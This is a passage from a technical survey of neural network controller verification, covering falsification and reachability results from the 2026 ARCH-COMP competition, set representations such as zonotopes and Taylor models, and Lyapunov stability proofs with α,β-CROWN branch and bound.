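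However, the pilot in this benchmark can accelerate upwards by at most a third of gravity. Suppose the aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder, descending at 25.5 feet per second, and immediately accelerates upwards at this limit. The benchmark's equations then give a distance of 108.9 feet after one second and 99.5 feet after two. No controller could satisfy the specification from this state or at the higher descent rate. At 22.5 feet per second, the same acceleration would keep the aircraft far enough apart. The tools found a failure at that rate only under the assumption that the pilot always chose the worst acceleration compatible with the advisory.

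### Proving that a simulated run fails

If a simulated run exceeds a limit by less than the simulation error, the real pendulum or airplane might not exceed it, so CORA repeats failing runs with reachability analysis. JuliaReach computes an enclosure of the run from the chosen starting state, so it does not need an ordinary simulation.

For each moment, both tools compute a set that contains the true state. They prove the violation if the whole set lies outside the permitted range at some time. With a limit of 1.5, for example, an enclosure of [1.52, 1.54] proves that the angle has exceeded the limit, but an enclosure of [1.49, 1.51] does not.

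Enclosing one run is much easier than enclosing all runs from a region, because the enclosing set only has to cover calculation errors. JuliaReach could therefore use an error tolerance of 10⁻² for the failing pendulum run and finish in 0.4 seconds. To prove the "less robust" controller safe, it used a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ and took almost 14 minutes.

### Magnetic levitation

The report by Khandait and colleagues covers a separate category of the 2026 competition, in which tools only search for failures. Each tool had ten attempts at every requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt. In one benchmark, a neural controller moves a levitating magnet to a reference position that can change several times during a 40-second run. The tools search for a sequence of reference positions between 1 and 3 that makes the controller fail.

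The controller may miss the reference by a small amount. At time t, the remaining margin is

d(t) = 0.005 + 0.03|Ref(t)| - |Pos(t) - Ref(t)|,

where Pos is the magnet's position. For Ref = 2, the permitted error is 0.065. Whenever the magnet is outside the tolerance between seconds 1 and 37, it must return within two seconds and then stay inside for at least one second. The score is

min over t in [1, 37] of max{ d(t), max over s in [t, t + 2] of min over r in [s, s + 1] of d(r) }.

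The innermost minimum gives the worst moment of a one-second period. The maximum over s selects the best such period that starts before the deadline, and the maximum with d(t) covers moments when the magnet is already inside the tolerance. The outer minimum gives the time t at which the controller comes closest to failing or, if it fails, fails by the most.

The benchmark has two versions. In the first, each team can choose the form of the reference signal, provided that any jumps are at least three seconds apart. In the second, the signal consists of exactly three constant segments. The teams chose quite different ways to search:

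- ARIsTEO fits a simple model to the simulated inputs and outputs, searches the model for failures and checks them on the real system. If a failure turns out to be spurious, it refines the model.
- ATheNA combines the score with a second one written by hand, and lowers the result by simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse input.
- GLLMPro asks a language model, GPT-5, for up to eight new signals at a time and gives it the requirement and the scores of earlier attempts.
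- Ψ-TaLiRo uses Bayesian optimization after 100 initial samples.

The table also includes ForeSee and plain random sampling. Each entry gives the number of successful attempts out of ten, followed by the average number of simulations in those attempts.

| Method | Free choice of signal | Three constant segments |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 10 (38.6) | 10 (277.2) |
| ARIsTEO | 3 (25.0) | 10 (129.2) |
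| ATheNA | 10 (198.3) | 10 (52.9) |
| ForeSee | 10 (72.9) | 10 (126.6) |
| GLLMPro | – | 10 (158.2) |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | 10 (366.9) | 10 (75.9) |

Every method found failures, so the controller does not meet the requirement. In the first version, random sampling needed fewer simulations than any other method that succeeded every time. ARIsTEO's average of 25 looks better only because it leaves out seven unsuccessful attempts. Random signals probably worked so well because a signal with many jumps gives the controller many chances to miss the deadline. The teams used different kinds of signals in this version, so the numbers are not directly comparable. With three constant segments, all the guided methods needed fewer simulations than random sampling.

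ATheNA needed the fewest simulations on average in the second version, but its developers had studied the model and written a score, weighted at 80%, that favours a low reference position around the middle of the run. The simulation count does not include this work. The competition's validation program also did not confirm the failures that ARIsTEO and ATheNA reported for this controller.

Raising the factor from 0.03 to 0.04 widens the tolerance, so fewer signals violate the requirement. With three segments, GLLMPro still found a violation in all ten attempts, ForeSee in five and Ψ-TaLiRo in none. Ψ-TaLiRo divided its 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for a model, which may have put it at a disadvantage. It did much better on another requirement, that the magnet rise above 3.2 and then settle near 2, finding a violation in all ten attempts after an average of 144 simulations.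 Random sampling found one in eight attempts, after an average of 457. Khandait and colleagues did not name a winner, because no tool was clearly better than all the others.

### When the search finds nothing

If a share p of all inputs fails, the probability that n independent random samples all miss the failures is (1 - p)ⁿ. For n = 1,500, this probability is 5% when p is 0.2%. After 1,500 random simulations without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.2% of inputs fail. But a controller may encounter those failing inputs much more often in use than in uniform sampling. The formula also does not apply to a guided search, because its samples depend on one another.

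Part-X, another algorithm in Ψ-TaLiRo, is meant to provide such a guarantee for guided search. It divides the input space into regions, models the score in each one and estimates the share of inputs that fail. For the magnet with three segments, its 95% confidence bounds on this share were 0 and 13.6%. Such bounds should be treated with caution, because in a benchmark with a line of five cars, Part-X found violations of one requirement in all ten attempts but reported zero for both bounds.

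Another benchmark is a steam condenser with a recurrent neural controller, which must keep the pressure between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of a run. None of the tools that tried it in 2026 found a failure, and Part-X gave an upper bound of zero when the tools could choose the form of the input signal. But in the 2025 edition, which used the same benchmark, FReaK found a failure in all ten attempts, after 45 simulations on average. FReaK did not take part in 2026.

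SobolBox, the sampling tool from the 2025 network competition, treats the network as a black box and samples its inputs with a Sobol sequence. It then refines the most extreme outputs with L-BFGS-B, a gradient-based local search that keeps the inputs within their limits, and checks the range of outputs against the specification. If it finds a violation, it returns "sat" and the failing input. Otherwise it usually returns "unsat", which its developer describes as "high-confidence but unsound".

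SobolBox can underestimate a range, whereas interval arithmetic can only overestimate it. In the small controller, for example, a search that sampled only positive states would find x' = 0 at every sample and report that specification B holds.

In the regular track of the competition, the organizers credited SobolBox with 317 correct "sat" answers and 1,122 correct "unsat" answers, and scored 55 results as wrong. For most problems, they did not know the right answer in advance and counted an "unsat" as correct unless another tool supplied a valid counterexample.

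The 55 wrong results come from a count with zero tolerance, which accepted a counterexample only if it violated the specification when the organizers ran it on their own computer. Because rounding can differ between computers, Kaulen and colleagues also counted the results with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, which accepts counterexamples that narrowly miss a violation. By this count, 437 of SobolBox's results were wrong. Its correct "sat" answers remained at 317, but its correct "unsat" answers fell to 740. The total is 1,494 in both counts, so 382 "unsat" answers changed from correct to wrong.

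Some of these 382 specifications may hold by an extremely small margin, in which case SobolBox gave the right answer. But sampling and local search cannot distinguish a specification that narrowly holds from one that narrowly fails at an untested point.

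## Reachable sets over time: the closed-loop benchmarks of 2026

Closed-loop reachability tools carry a whole set of states forward in time, rather than following one run at a time as falsification tools do, and check that the set never includes an unsafe state. OVERT did this with mixed-integer programs for plants in discrete time. Most of the 2026 benchmarks use differential equations, so a proof must also cover the times between the controller's commands.

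### One control period

Most neural controllers run on digital hardware. They read the state at fixed intervals and hold each command until the next reading. Engineers call this sample-and-hold. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, describe how the tool CORA handles one such control period:

1. Pass the current set of states through the network and enclose all the commands that can result.
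2. Combine the states and the commands into one larger set. The command becomes an extra state variable whose rate of change is zero, because the controller holds it constant.
3. Integrate the plant's equations over the period. This gives one set that contains every state at the end of the period and another that contains every state during it.
4. Compare the second set with the specification, drop the command from the first, and start the next period from there.

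The small controller fits this scheme if each command lasts one second and the plant is ẋ = u, where ẋ is the rate of change of x. The state then moves from x to x + u, as before.

Discrete-time plants require no integration, so the software that Li and colleagues describe bounds the combined system one step at a time.

### Why the command must stay tied to the state

In the small example, the range from interval arithmetic grows with each step, although the true range shrinks. The zonotope does much better, but not because it bounds the command more tightly. Its enclosure of the command in the first step is

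u = -0.75x - 0.125 + e, with e between -0.375 and 0.375.

This allows commands from -1.25 to 1, a wider range than the exact [-1, 0.5] that interval arithmetic finds. But the formula also records that a larger x comes with a smaller u. Adding x cancels most of the x term:

x' = 0.25x - 0.125 + e,

which lies in [-0.75, 0.5]. If a tool kept only the range of u and added the range of x, it would get [-2.25, 2], which is worse than interval arithmetic.

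For the second step, suppose that the tool turns the zonotope back into the box [-0.75, 0.5] and encloses both ReLUs again over this range. The result is

x' = 0.3x - 0.075 + e, with e between -0.225 and 0.225,

so the state lies in [-0.525, 0.3].

| Method | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [-2, 1.5] | [-3.5, 2.5] |
| Zonotope, turned into a box after step one | [-0.75, 0.5] | [-0.525, 0.3] |
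| True range | [-0.5, 0] | [-0.25, 0] |

The zonotope's range shrinks more slowly than the true range. It is 2.5 times as wide after one step and 3.3 times as wide after two. After the first step no reachable state is positive, so each ReLU is either always active or always inactive, but the zonotope still includes positive states and the tool has to relax both ReLUs again.

Turning the zonotope into a box does no harm here because there is only one state variable. With several variables, a box would also lose the relationships between them, which leads to the wrapping effect. Closed-loop tools are therefore designed to represent sets in ways that preserve the dependencies among the state variables and between the state and the command.

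### Taylor models

A Taylor model describes a quantity as a polynomial plus a remainder, an interval that contains the polynomial's error. The polynomial's variables usually stand for the starting state, so the model preserves the quantity's dependence on that state.

Consider a plant with ẋ = -x + u, where the starting state x₀ and the command u both lie in [-1, 1] and the control period is 0.1 seconds. The state cannot leave [-1, 1], because the plant pulls it towards u. A first-order Taylor expansion in time gives

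x(0.1) = x₀ + 0.1(-x₀ + u) + r = 0.9x₀ + 0.1u + r.

The remainder r depends on the second derivative of x, which is x - u, so it lies between -2 and 2. The size of r is therefore at most 0.5 × 0.1² × 2 = 0.01. Including the second-order term changes the polynomial to 0.905x₀ + 0.095u and reduces the largest possible remainder to about 0.0003. A tool can increase precision by using a higher order or shorter time steps, but both require more computation.

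Networks are harder to handle in this form. According to *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026), passing linear Taylor models through a network layer by layer often gives loose bounds, because each layer is relaxed independently of the layers after it. Higher-order models can take a prohibitive amount of computation. The paper instead uses CROWN, which computes linear bounds on a network's output by working backwards from the output to the input. The paper requires the upper and lower bounds to have the same slope, so that the command is again a linear function plus an interval, as in the zonotope's formula for u above.

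CROWN-Reach, a tool from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, also combines CROWN bounds for the network with Taylor models for the plant. JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network, so it has to convert between them in every control period. Kochdumper and colleagues point out that JuliaReach loses dependencies when it encloses a Taylor model in a zonotope.

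### Polynomial zonotopes

CORA uses one kind of set for both the network and the plant. A polynomial zonotope is a zonotope whose parameters can also appear as powers and products:

x = c + Σᵢ mᵢ(α) gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼ qⱼ.

Each mᵢ(α) is a product of powers such as α₁³α₂, the vectors gᵢ and qⱼ are generators, and every α and β lies between -1 and 1. The same α can appear in many terms, which lets the set represent dependence, while each β appears in only one, which suits approximation errors. Because of the powers, the set can have curved sides and be nonconvex. For example, the points (α, α²) form a piece of a parabola, which an ordinary zonotope could only enclose in a parallelogram.

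To pass such a set through a ReLU, Kochdumper and colleagues replace the ReLU with a quadratic function and add an interval for the error. If the ReLU's input lies between l < 0 and u > 0, where u is again an upper bound, one choice is the quadratic that is 0 with slope 0 at l and equals u at u. For the range [-1, 1] this gives

h ≈ 0.25(z + 1)²,

which is never too low and at most 0.25 too high. Substituting it for both ReLUs of the small controller gives

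x' = -0.125(1 - x)² + e, with e between -0.125 and 0.25.

On [-1, 1] the quadratic term has the exact range [-0.5, 0], so x' lies in [-0.625, 0.25]. This is tighter than the zonotope's [-0.75, 0.5], but still too wide for specification A. Finding the exact range of a polynomial for every neuron would take too much computation, so Kochdumper and colleagues bound each term separately, which gives a slightly wider range of [-0.625, 0.375].

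When CORA combines the states with the commands, it aligns the α parameters they share, so the command remains a function of the state during integration. The errors have their own generators. Kochdumper and colleagues say this prevents the rapid growth of remainders they observed with Taylor models. A likely reason is that generators can rotate with the set, whereas an interval remainder has to be enclosed in a new box each time.

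The number of terms grows with each quadratic layer, so the tool has to simplify the set occasionally or use linear approximations in some layers. On the ACAS Xu networks, Kochdumper and colleagues used quadratics for the first two layers and linear functions for the rest.

In 2022, Kochdumper and colleagues reported that their method was faster than the other tools on all but two closed-loop benchmarks. On a ReLU controller for TORA, a cart with a rotating weight, their method took 13 seconds and JuliaReach took 2,040. On a unicycle model of a car, the times were 3 and 93 seconds. However, they copied the other tools' times from earlier papers, which used different computers.

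### The 2026 competition

The ARCH-COMP category for neural controllers provides a fairer comparison, because all the tools run on the same server. CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax took part in 2026. The 12 benchmarks were the same as in 2025, when NNV also took part (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). Each team chose its own settings for each benchmark. Sasaki and colleagues stress that the aim is to show what current tools can do, not to rank them. Running times also depend on the programming language, and the server's description lists no graphics processor, which CROWN-Reach could have used to compute its bounds faster.

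The table gives the time in seconds for each completed proof. A dash means the tool has no reported result. The table leaves out the collision avoidance system VerticalCAS, the benchmarks that the tools falsified, and two other TORA controllers, which all three tools proved safe in less than eight seconds each. It also leaves out immrax, which analyzed a different version of the closed loop.

| Benchmark | State variables | Control periods | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
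|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 4 | 20 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | 4 | 20 | Unknown | 67 | 825 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | Smaller starting set only |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 30 | 412 | 135 | Not proved |
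| Navigation, controller trained on sets | 4 | 30 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Unknown | – | Smaller starting set only |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | Smaller starting set only | Unknown | – |

CROWN-Reach's cart-pole result is listed as "Balancing", presumably the same benchmark. Compared with 2022, CORA's speed advantage over JuliaReach was much smaller on TORA and had reversed on the unicycle, where JuliaReach was slightly faster.

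Some of the proofs cover less than the written specification. VerticalCAS requires the aircraft to stay apart for any choice of acceleration compatible with the advisory. All the tools checked a pilot who always chooses the middle acceleration, and only CORA and CROWN-Reach also checked one who always chooses the worst. A pilot who varies the acceleration could reach other states and receive other advisories. On the unicycle, JuliaReach treated a small disturbance as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover disturbances that change during the run.

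### Splitting the starting set: the quadrotor and the double pendulum

The quadrotor has to climb to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there, within a five-second horizon. Its three position coordinates and three velocity components can each start anywhere between -0.4 and 0.4, while its angles and rotation rates start at zero. The controller has three hidden layers of 64 sigmoid neurons.

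CORA proved the specification in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 = 1,024 boxes and took almost an hour, even though it processed them in parallel. JuliaReach was not precise enough for the full set, but it proved the specification in 9.5 seconds when all six variables started between -0.004 and 0.004. Each of these ranges is a hundredth of the original, so the smaller set has a trillionth of the volume.

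Splitting a set helps because each smaller set leaves fewer neurons unstable, and the plant's equations are closer to linear over it. But with six uncertain variables, a set description that stays tight without splitting has a large advantage, which probably explains CORA's result.

On the "less robust" double pendulum, CORA returned "unknown" after 5.6 seconds. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both proved the specification by splitting the starting set into boxes. CROWN-Reach used 225 boxes and took 67 seconds, while JuliaReach used 72 and took about twelve times as long.

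CROWN-Reach split the set by cutting each angle into five parts and each velocity into three, while JuliaReach cut each angle into two, the first link's velocity into three and the second's into six. With different settings, any of these tools might do noticeably better or worse, and CORA's "unknown" after a few seconds is not strong evidence that its method cannot prove this benchmark.

### Training a controller that is easier to verify

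In the navigation benchmark, a robot starts near the point (3, 3) and must be within 0.5 of the origin in both coordinates after six seconds. An obstacle occupying the square from (1, 1) to (2, 2) blocks the direct path, so the controller has to steer around it.

The benchmark has two controllers with the same architecture, two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs. The developers trained the first by ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour on individual states. They trained the second by representing uncertainty about the state as a set and updating the weights using the whole set of inputs.

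CORA took 412 seconds to verify the standard controller, and succeeded only by splitting the set recursively. It verified the controller trained on sets in 2.3 seconds, about 180 times as fast. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 640 boxes for the standard controller and 25 for the one trained on sets. JuliaReach verified only the controller trained on sets.

Here, the training method affected verification time more than the choice of tool did, but this comparison covers only one pair of controllers. Sparse weights had a similar effect in the experiments with Sherlock and OVERT. A controller that is easy to verify may not perform best in other respects.

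### Two benchmarks that remain open

In the docking benchmark, one spacecraft approaches another and must obey a speed limit that falls as it gets closer:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance.

The limit applies for 40 seconds. The plant is linear and the controller has two hidden layers of 256 tanh neurons. No tool has proved the specification for the full starting set.

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the specification, the only nonlinear one in the competition. But the CORA team reports that its reachable set "explodes over time" even though simulated runs appear stable. A set that grows that much would probably be too loose to verify even a linear speed limit, so the specification's nonlinearity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

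The margin is also very small. Both coordinates of the spacecraft start between 70 and 106, and both velocity components between -0.28 and 0.28. In the worst case, the distance is about 99, the speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so even a small overestimate of the speed in the first few moments would make a proof impossible. JuliaReach succeeded when it halved the range of initial velocities, which raises the initial margin from 0.007 to about 0.2. By comparison, the two cars in the cruise control benchmark start at least 26 units further apart than the safe distance, and all four tools verified that benchmark.

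The cart-pole is a pole on a cart that moves along a rail. The cart's position and the pole's angle start within 0.1 of zero. Between seconds 8 and 10, these two and the pole's angular velocity must be within 0.001 of zero. The controller issues a command every 0.02 seconds, so the proof has to cover 500 control periods. The enclosure of the reachable states must shrink by a factor of 100 in position and angle, although every period adds some error.

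CORA proved the specification in 227 seconds, but only after reducing the radius of the starting set to 40% in each of the four dimensions, which leaves about 2.6% of the original volume. Its results table marks the case as verified, with an asterisk, so a count of proved benchmarks could easily overstate the result.

### A different reading of the closed loop

The tool immrax turns the closed loop into a larger system in which a single trajectory describes a whole reachable set. With one state variable, this trajectory can follow the two ends of an interval. immrax is very fast, and needed 0.12 seconds for the cruise control benchmark. But it does not support sample-and-hold, so it models the controller as adjusting its command continuously.

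Replacing sample-and-hold with continuous control can change the verdict. If the small controller works continuously, the state follows ẋ = -x when it is positive and ẋ = -0.5x when it is negative. After one second, a run from x = 1 has reached 0.37 and a run from x = -1 has reached -0.61. Specification A, which allows only states between -0.6 and 0.1, therefore fails at both ends, although it holds with sample-and-hold. The continuous runs end farther from zero because their command weakens as the state approaches zero, while a held command stays at its initial strength.

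Something similar may happen in the single pendulum benchmark. The pendulum starts at an angle between 1 and 1.175 radians and must stay between 0 and 1 from 0.5 seconds onwards. The other three tools proved this for a sample-and-hold controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds. In immrax's simulation with continuous feedback, the pendulum started at the largest allowed angle and velocity and did not reach the permitted range in time. These results do not contradict each other because they concern different systems. Sample-and-hold is closer to how a digital controller operates.

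The result for attitude control, which means controlling a body's orientation, is less clear. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues name it as the other benchmark where the interpretation used for immrax led to a different result in 2025. The 2026 report lists the specification as falsified in immrax's results table but as verified by immrax in the accompanying text.

### Why small networks are still difficult

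The controllers in the competition have at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers, 12 inputs and six outputs. MIPVerify had already handled a far larger digit classifier in open-loop problems. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the gap to the repeated interaction between the network and the plant, which can make the computed sets grow until they are useless. They say the cart-pole is difficult because its commands are issued at a high frequency.

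The difficulty of a benchmark depends only partly on its number of periods. Cruise control and the quadrotor both have 50, but CORA took ten times as long on the quadrotor, and JuliaReach failed on the quadrotor's full starting set. The size of the starting set, the margin in the specification and how the controller was trained also seem to matter.

The set of solved benchmarks hardly changed between 2025 and 2026. The main improvement was in speed. JuliaReach's time on the "less robust" double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14 after its developers rewrote the Taylor model libraries. Sasaki and colleagues call for larger networks, more complex plants and a standard file format that specifies the control period and how the controller and plant connect. The specifications are currently in a plain text file.

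### Controllers that use a camera

All of these controllers receive a few numbers, such as angles and speeds. A controller that uses a camera receives an image, and it is hard to define which images it might see in a given state. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, addressed this for an aircraft taxiing along a runway by placing an image generator before the controller. The generator maps the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two variables for other visual differences to an image of 8 × 16 pixels, so the combined network has only four inputs. They divided the states into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering command in each, and proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from most positions if its initial heading error is reasonably small. If it starts anywhere on the runway with a heading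 error below 10 degrees, it reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and remains there. These guarantees cover only images that the generator can produce. The 2026 paper *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* replaces such generators with models whose extra inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting. Its models were more accurate than the original generator on held-out runway images, but the paper applies its verification procedure only to emergency braking. Using an earlier generator of greyscale images, the procedure verified 6,536 of 10,000 cells and falsified the other 3,464. The method of Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, had left 38% of the state space undecided. The complete analysis took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, and it also does not guarantee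 anything about images from a real camera.

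## Branch and bound: proving a neural controller stable

The closed-loop proofs so far cover a fixed number of steps, and every additional step makes the computed sets looser or the program larger. But a controller that holds a pendulum upright has to do so indefinitely. Control engineers prove this kind of stability with a Lyapunov function, which reduces a claim about all future steps to a condition on a single step. A verifier can check that condition by bounding a function over a region of states and splitting the region wherever the bound is too loose.

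### A function that falls at every step

A Lyapunov function V gives every state a number, much like an energy. It is 0 at the target state and positive everywhere else. If g(x) is the state that follows x, the condition that Li and colleagues check in discrete time is

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 - κ) V(x),

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. The condition has to hold for every x in a region that no run can leave. After t steps, V is then at most (1 - κ)ᵗ times its starting value. With κ = 0.1, it falls below half after seven steps and below a thousandth after 66, so the state approaches the target. The states whose runs converge in this way form the region of attraction.

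For the small controller, the target is x = 0 and V(x) = |x| = h1 + h2 is a Lyapunov function. A positive state moves to 0 and a negative state moves halfway to 0, so V(x') is at most half of V(x). Because this bound holds for every state, it also applies at every later step.

Runs must not leave the region, but verifiers work on boxes, and a run can leave a box even while V is falling. Suppose V = x₁² + 100x₂² and the box is [-1, 1]². A step from (0, 0.9) to (2, 0) lowers V from 81 to 4 but ends outside the box, where nobody has checked the condition. In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) first proved the condition on the whole box and then took the largest set of the form "V is at most ρ" that fits inside it. Since V falls at every step, no run can leave such a set.

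Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, replaced this with a weaker requirement. For every x in the box, at least one of the following must hold:

- V(x) ≥ ρ
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 - κ) V(x), and g(x) is in the box

The certified region is the part of the box where V is below ρ. States with a larger V need no proof, and the region can extend to the sides of the box. In an example by Yang and colleagues, the plant and controller together give x' = 0.9x in two dimensions, with V = x₁² + x₂² and the box [-1, 1]². The older method certifies the disc inside the square, which covers 79% of its area, and the newer one certifies the whole square. The gap widens with dimension, and in six dimensions a ball fills only about 8% of the box around it.

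The same approach can allow for disturbances. Li and colleagues let a disturbance raise V by up to v per step, so that V(x') ≤ (1 - κ)V(x) + v. If v ≤ κρ and the next state always stays in the box, a run that starts with V ≤ ρ keeps V ≤ ρ. For the small controller, κ = 0.5 and ρ = 1, so the state stays in [-1, 1] as long as no disturbance moves it by more than 0.5 in any step.

### Checking the condition with mixed-integer programs

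Dai and colleagues represented the controller, the Lyapunov function and the plant as networks, so a mixed-integer program could encode the whole condition exactly. The networks use leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative values by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. They trained the plant network on simulations of the original equations.

The Lyapunov function V has two parts: a network shifted to be 0 at the target, and a sum of absolute values that grows with the distance from the target. The second part is included because V must never be negative. A ReLU network is usually linear near any given point, and a linear function that is 0 at the target is negative on one side of it.

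The verifier solves two programs, one maximizing the amount by which V falls short of a small positive function and the other maximizing V(x') - (1 - κ)V(x). Both quantities are 0 at the target, so neither maximum can be negative. If both maxima are 0, the condition holds throughout the box. Otherwise the solver returns the state with the worst violation, and training uses it to change the controller and V together. Dai and colleagues tried both adding such states to a training set and reducing the maximum violation directly by gradient descent.

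| System | State variables | Plant network | Controller | Lyapunov network | Time, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 5, 5 | 2, 2 | 8, 4, 4 | Up to 3 hours |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 7, 7 | 6, 4 | 10, 10, 4 | 1 day |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | 10, 10 | 16, 8 | 16, 12, 8 | 3 days |

The network columns give the sizes of the hidden layers. The planar quadrotor moves only in a vertical plane. Its second program contains V twice, so it has about 72 neurons, not counting those that limit the command. Dai and colleagues identify solving the mixed-integer programs as the bottleneck.

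For the pendulum, the verified box includes every angle and angular velocities up to 5 in either direction. For the planar quadrotor, it includes positions up to 0.75 from the target, tilts up to 90 degrees and velocities up to 4. In 10,000 simulations from a slightly larger box, the neural controller brought the quadrotor to its target 9,996 times. A linear-quadratic regulator, a standard linear controller, succeeded 8,078 times. Dai and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the limits on thrust, which the linear controller does not take into account.

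*Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023) kept the mixed-integer verifier but added a faster, approximate gradient-based check to the training. According to Yang and colleagues, its method, DITL, scaled to a cart-pole with four state variables. They also found that its code for a model aircraft with six state variables left out parts of the region it was supposed to check. After its developers corrected the code, training no longer succeeded.

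### Carrying linear bounds backwards

Yang and colleagues checked their controllers with α,β-CROWN, which bounds a function without a mixed-integer solver. The function can combine the controller, the plant and V, as long as the program can bound each elementary operation with linear functions. Li and colleagues describe the basic procedure, called backward bound propagation. For an upper bound on a ReLU network's output, it works as follows:

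1. Write the output as a linear function of the last layer's ReLUs.
2. Replace every ReLU with a line in terms of its input. A ReLU with a positive coefficient gets a line above its graph, and one with a negative coefficient gets a line below it.
3. Express the inputs of these ReLUs in terms of the previous layer, and repeat until only the network's inputs remain.
4. Find the largest value of the resulting linear function over the box. This takes only additions and multiplications.

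For an unstable ReLU with input z, the upper line is the top edge of the triangle relaxation. The lower line is h = αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The triangle depends on the range of z, which the verifier finds by running the same procedure while treating z as the network's output.

In the small controller, x' = x - h1 + 0.5 h2. The first ReLU has a negative coefficient, so it gets the lower line h1 ≥ αx. The second has a positive coefficient, so it gets the upper line h2 ≤ 0.5 - 0.5x. Substitution gives

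x' ≤ (0.75 - α)x + 0.25,

and the largest value of the right-hand side over [-1, 1] is |0.75 - α| + 0.25. This is 1 for α = 0, 0.5 for α = 1 and 0.25 for α = 0.75. The last value equals the bound from the linear program with the triangle relaxation.

The "α" in α,β-CROWN refers to this choice of slope. Kaulen and colleagues report that the tool adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, for the hidden layers as well as the output. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the adjustment can stop at any time without affecting soundness. The lower bound on x' has its own slope, and setting it to 1 for the second ReLU gives the exact bound, -0.5.

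The program also bounds the plant's functions with lines. If θ lies between 0 and 1, for example, sin θ is at least 0.841θ, roughly the line joining the curve's endpoints, and at most θ, the tangent at 0. For a product of two variables, the program uses standard linear bounds that depend on the variables' ranges. OVERT needed several linear pieces and binary variables for such functions, whereas α,β-CROWN starts with one line above and one below and gains precision by splitting.

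Li and colleagues compare the running time of one backward pass to that of computing a gradient. A GPU can process tens of thousands of boxes at once.

### Splitting states and neurons

The tuned bound of 0.25 still exceeds the upper limit of 0.1 in specification A. Branch and bound divides the problem, bounds each part and divides again only the parts that remain unproved. In the small example, splitting at x = 0 is enough to prove A. Neither ReLU is unstable in either half, so the bounds become exact and the upper bound falls to 0.

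When a problem has several inputs, the verifier has to choose which one to split. Li and colleagues usually split the input with the largest product of side length and coefficient in the linear bound, rather than the one with the longest side. If the bound is 3x₁ + 0.1x₂ and the sides have lengths 0.5 and 2, they would split x₁, because moving across its side changes the bound by 1.5, compared with 0.2 for x₂.

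Lyapunov conditions are hardest to prove near the target. With V = |x| and κ = 0.4, the small controller satisfies V(x') - 0.6V(x) ≤ 0 with a margin of 0.1|x| on the negative side, which shrinks to zero at x = 0. If a cell has 0 in its interior, both ReLUs are unstable and the upper bound is positive, however small the cell is. Halving [-1, 1] puts a boundary at 0, but repeatedly halving [-1, 0.9] never does. Yang and colleagues therefore changed α,β-CROWN to favour splits at the target.

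Li and colleagues also allow a small tolerance. In their example, V(x') may be as large as (1 - κ)V(x) + 10⁻⁶. With κ = 0.1, this proves only that V eventually falls to about 10⁻⁵, which may be enough in practice but is weaker than convergence to the target. For continuous-time plants, they leave out a small region around the target. The proof then requires V to fall at a sufficient rate everywhere else in the certified region, and the motion to point inwards where the certified region meets the side of the box. Every run from the certified region then enters the small region in finite time.

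Splitting inputs suits controllers with a few state variables. A network that takes images has thousands of inputs, so α,β-CROWN can instead split on whether a neuron is on or off, as Reluplex does. This doesn't shrink the input box, so the verifier has to account for the new condition in some other way.

Suppose the verifier splits the second ReLU of the small controller and considers the branch where it is off. In that branch h2 = 0 and x ≥ 0. The upper line for the first ReLU, h1 ≤ 0.5x + 0.5, gives

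x' = x - h1 ≥ 0.5x - 0.5.

Over the whole box [-1, 1], the right-hand side falls to -1. It does so at x = -1, a state that the split has excluded. To use this information, the verifier subtracts βx for some β ≥ 0. Since x is never negative in this branch, the subtraction can only lower the right-hand side, and the bound remains valid:

x' ≥ (0.5 - β)x - 0.5.

The smallest value over the box is now -|0.5 - β| - 0.5. With β = 0 it is still -1, but with β = 0.5 it is -0.5, which is enough to prove the lower limit in A. The multiplier β penalizes states outside the branch. Each split neuron has its own multiplier, and the verifier can tune all the multipliers together with the slopes.

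Li and colleagues usually run branch and bound last. α,β-CROWN first searches for a counterexample by projected gradient descent, then tries a single pass of bound propagation, and splits the box only if both are inconclusive. It keeps searching for counterexamples in the smaller boxes during branch and bound.

### Stability proofs in 2024

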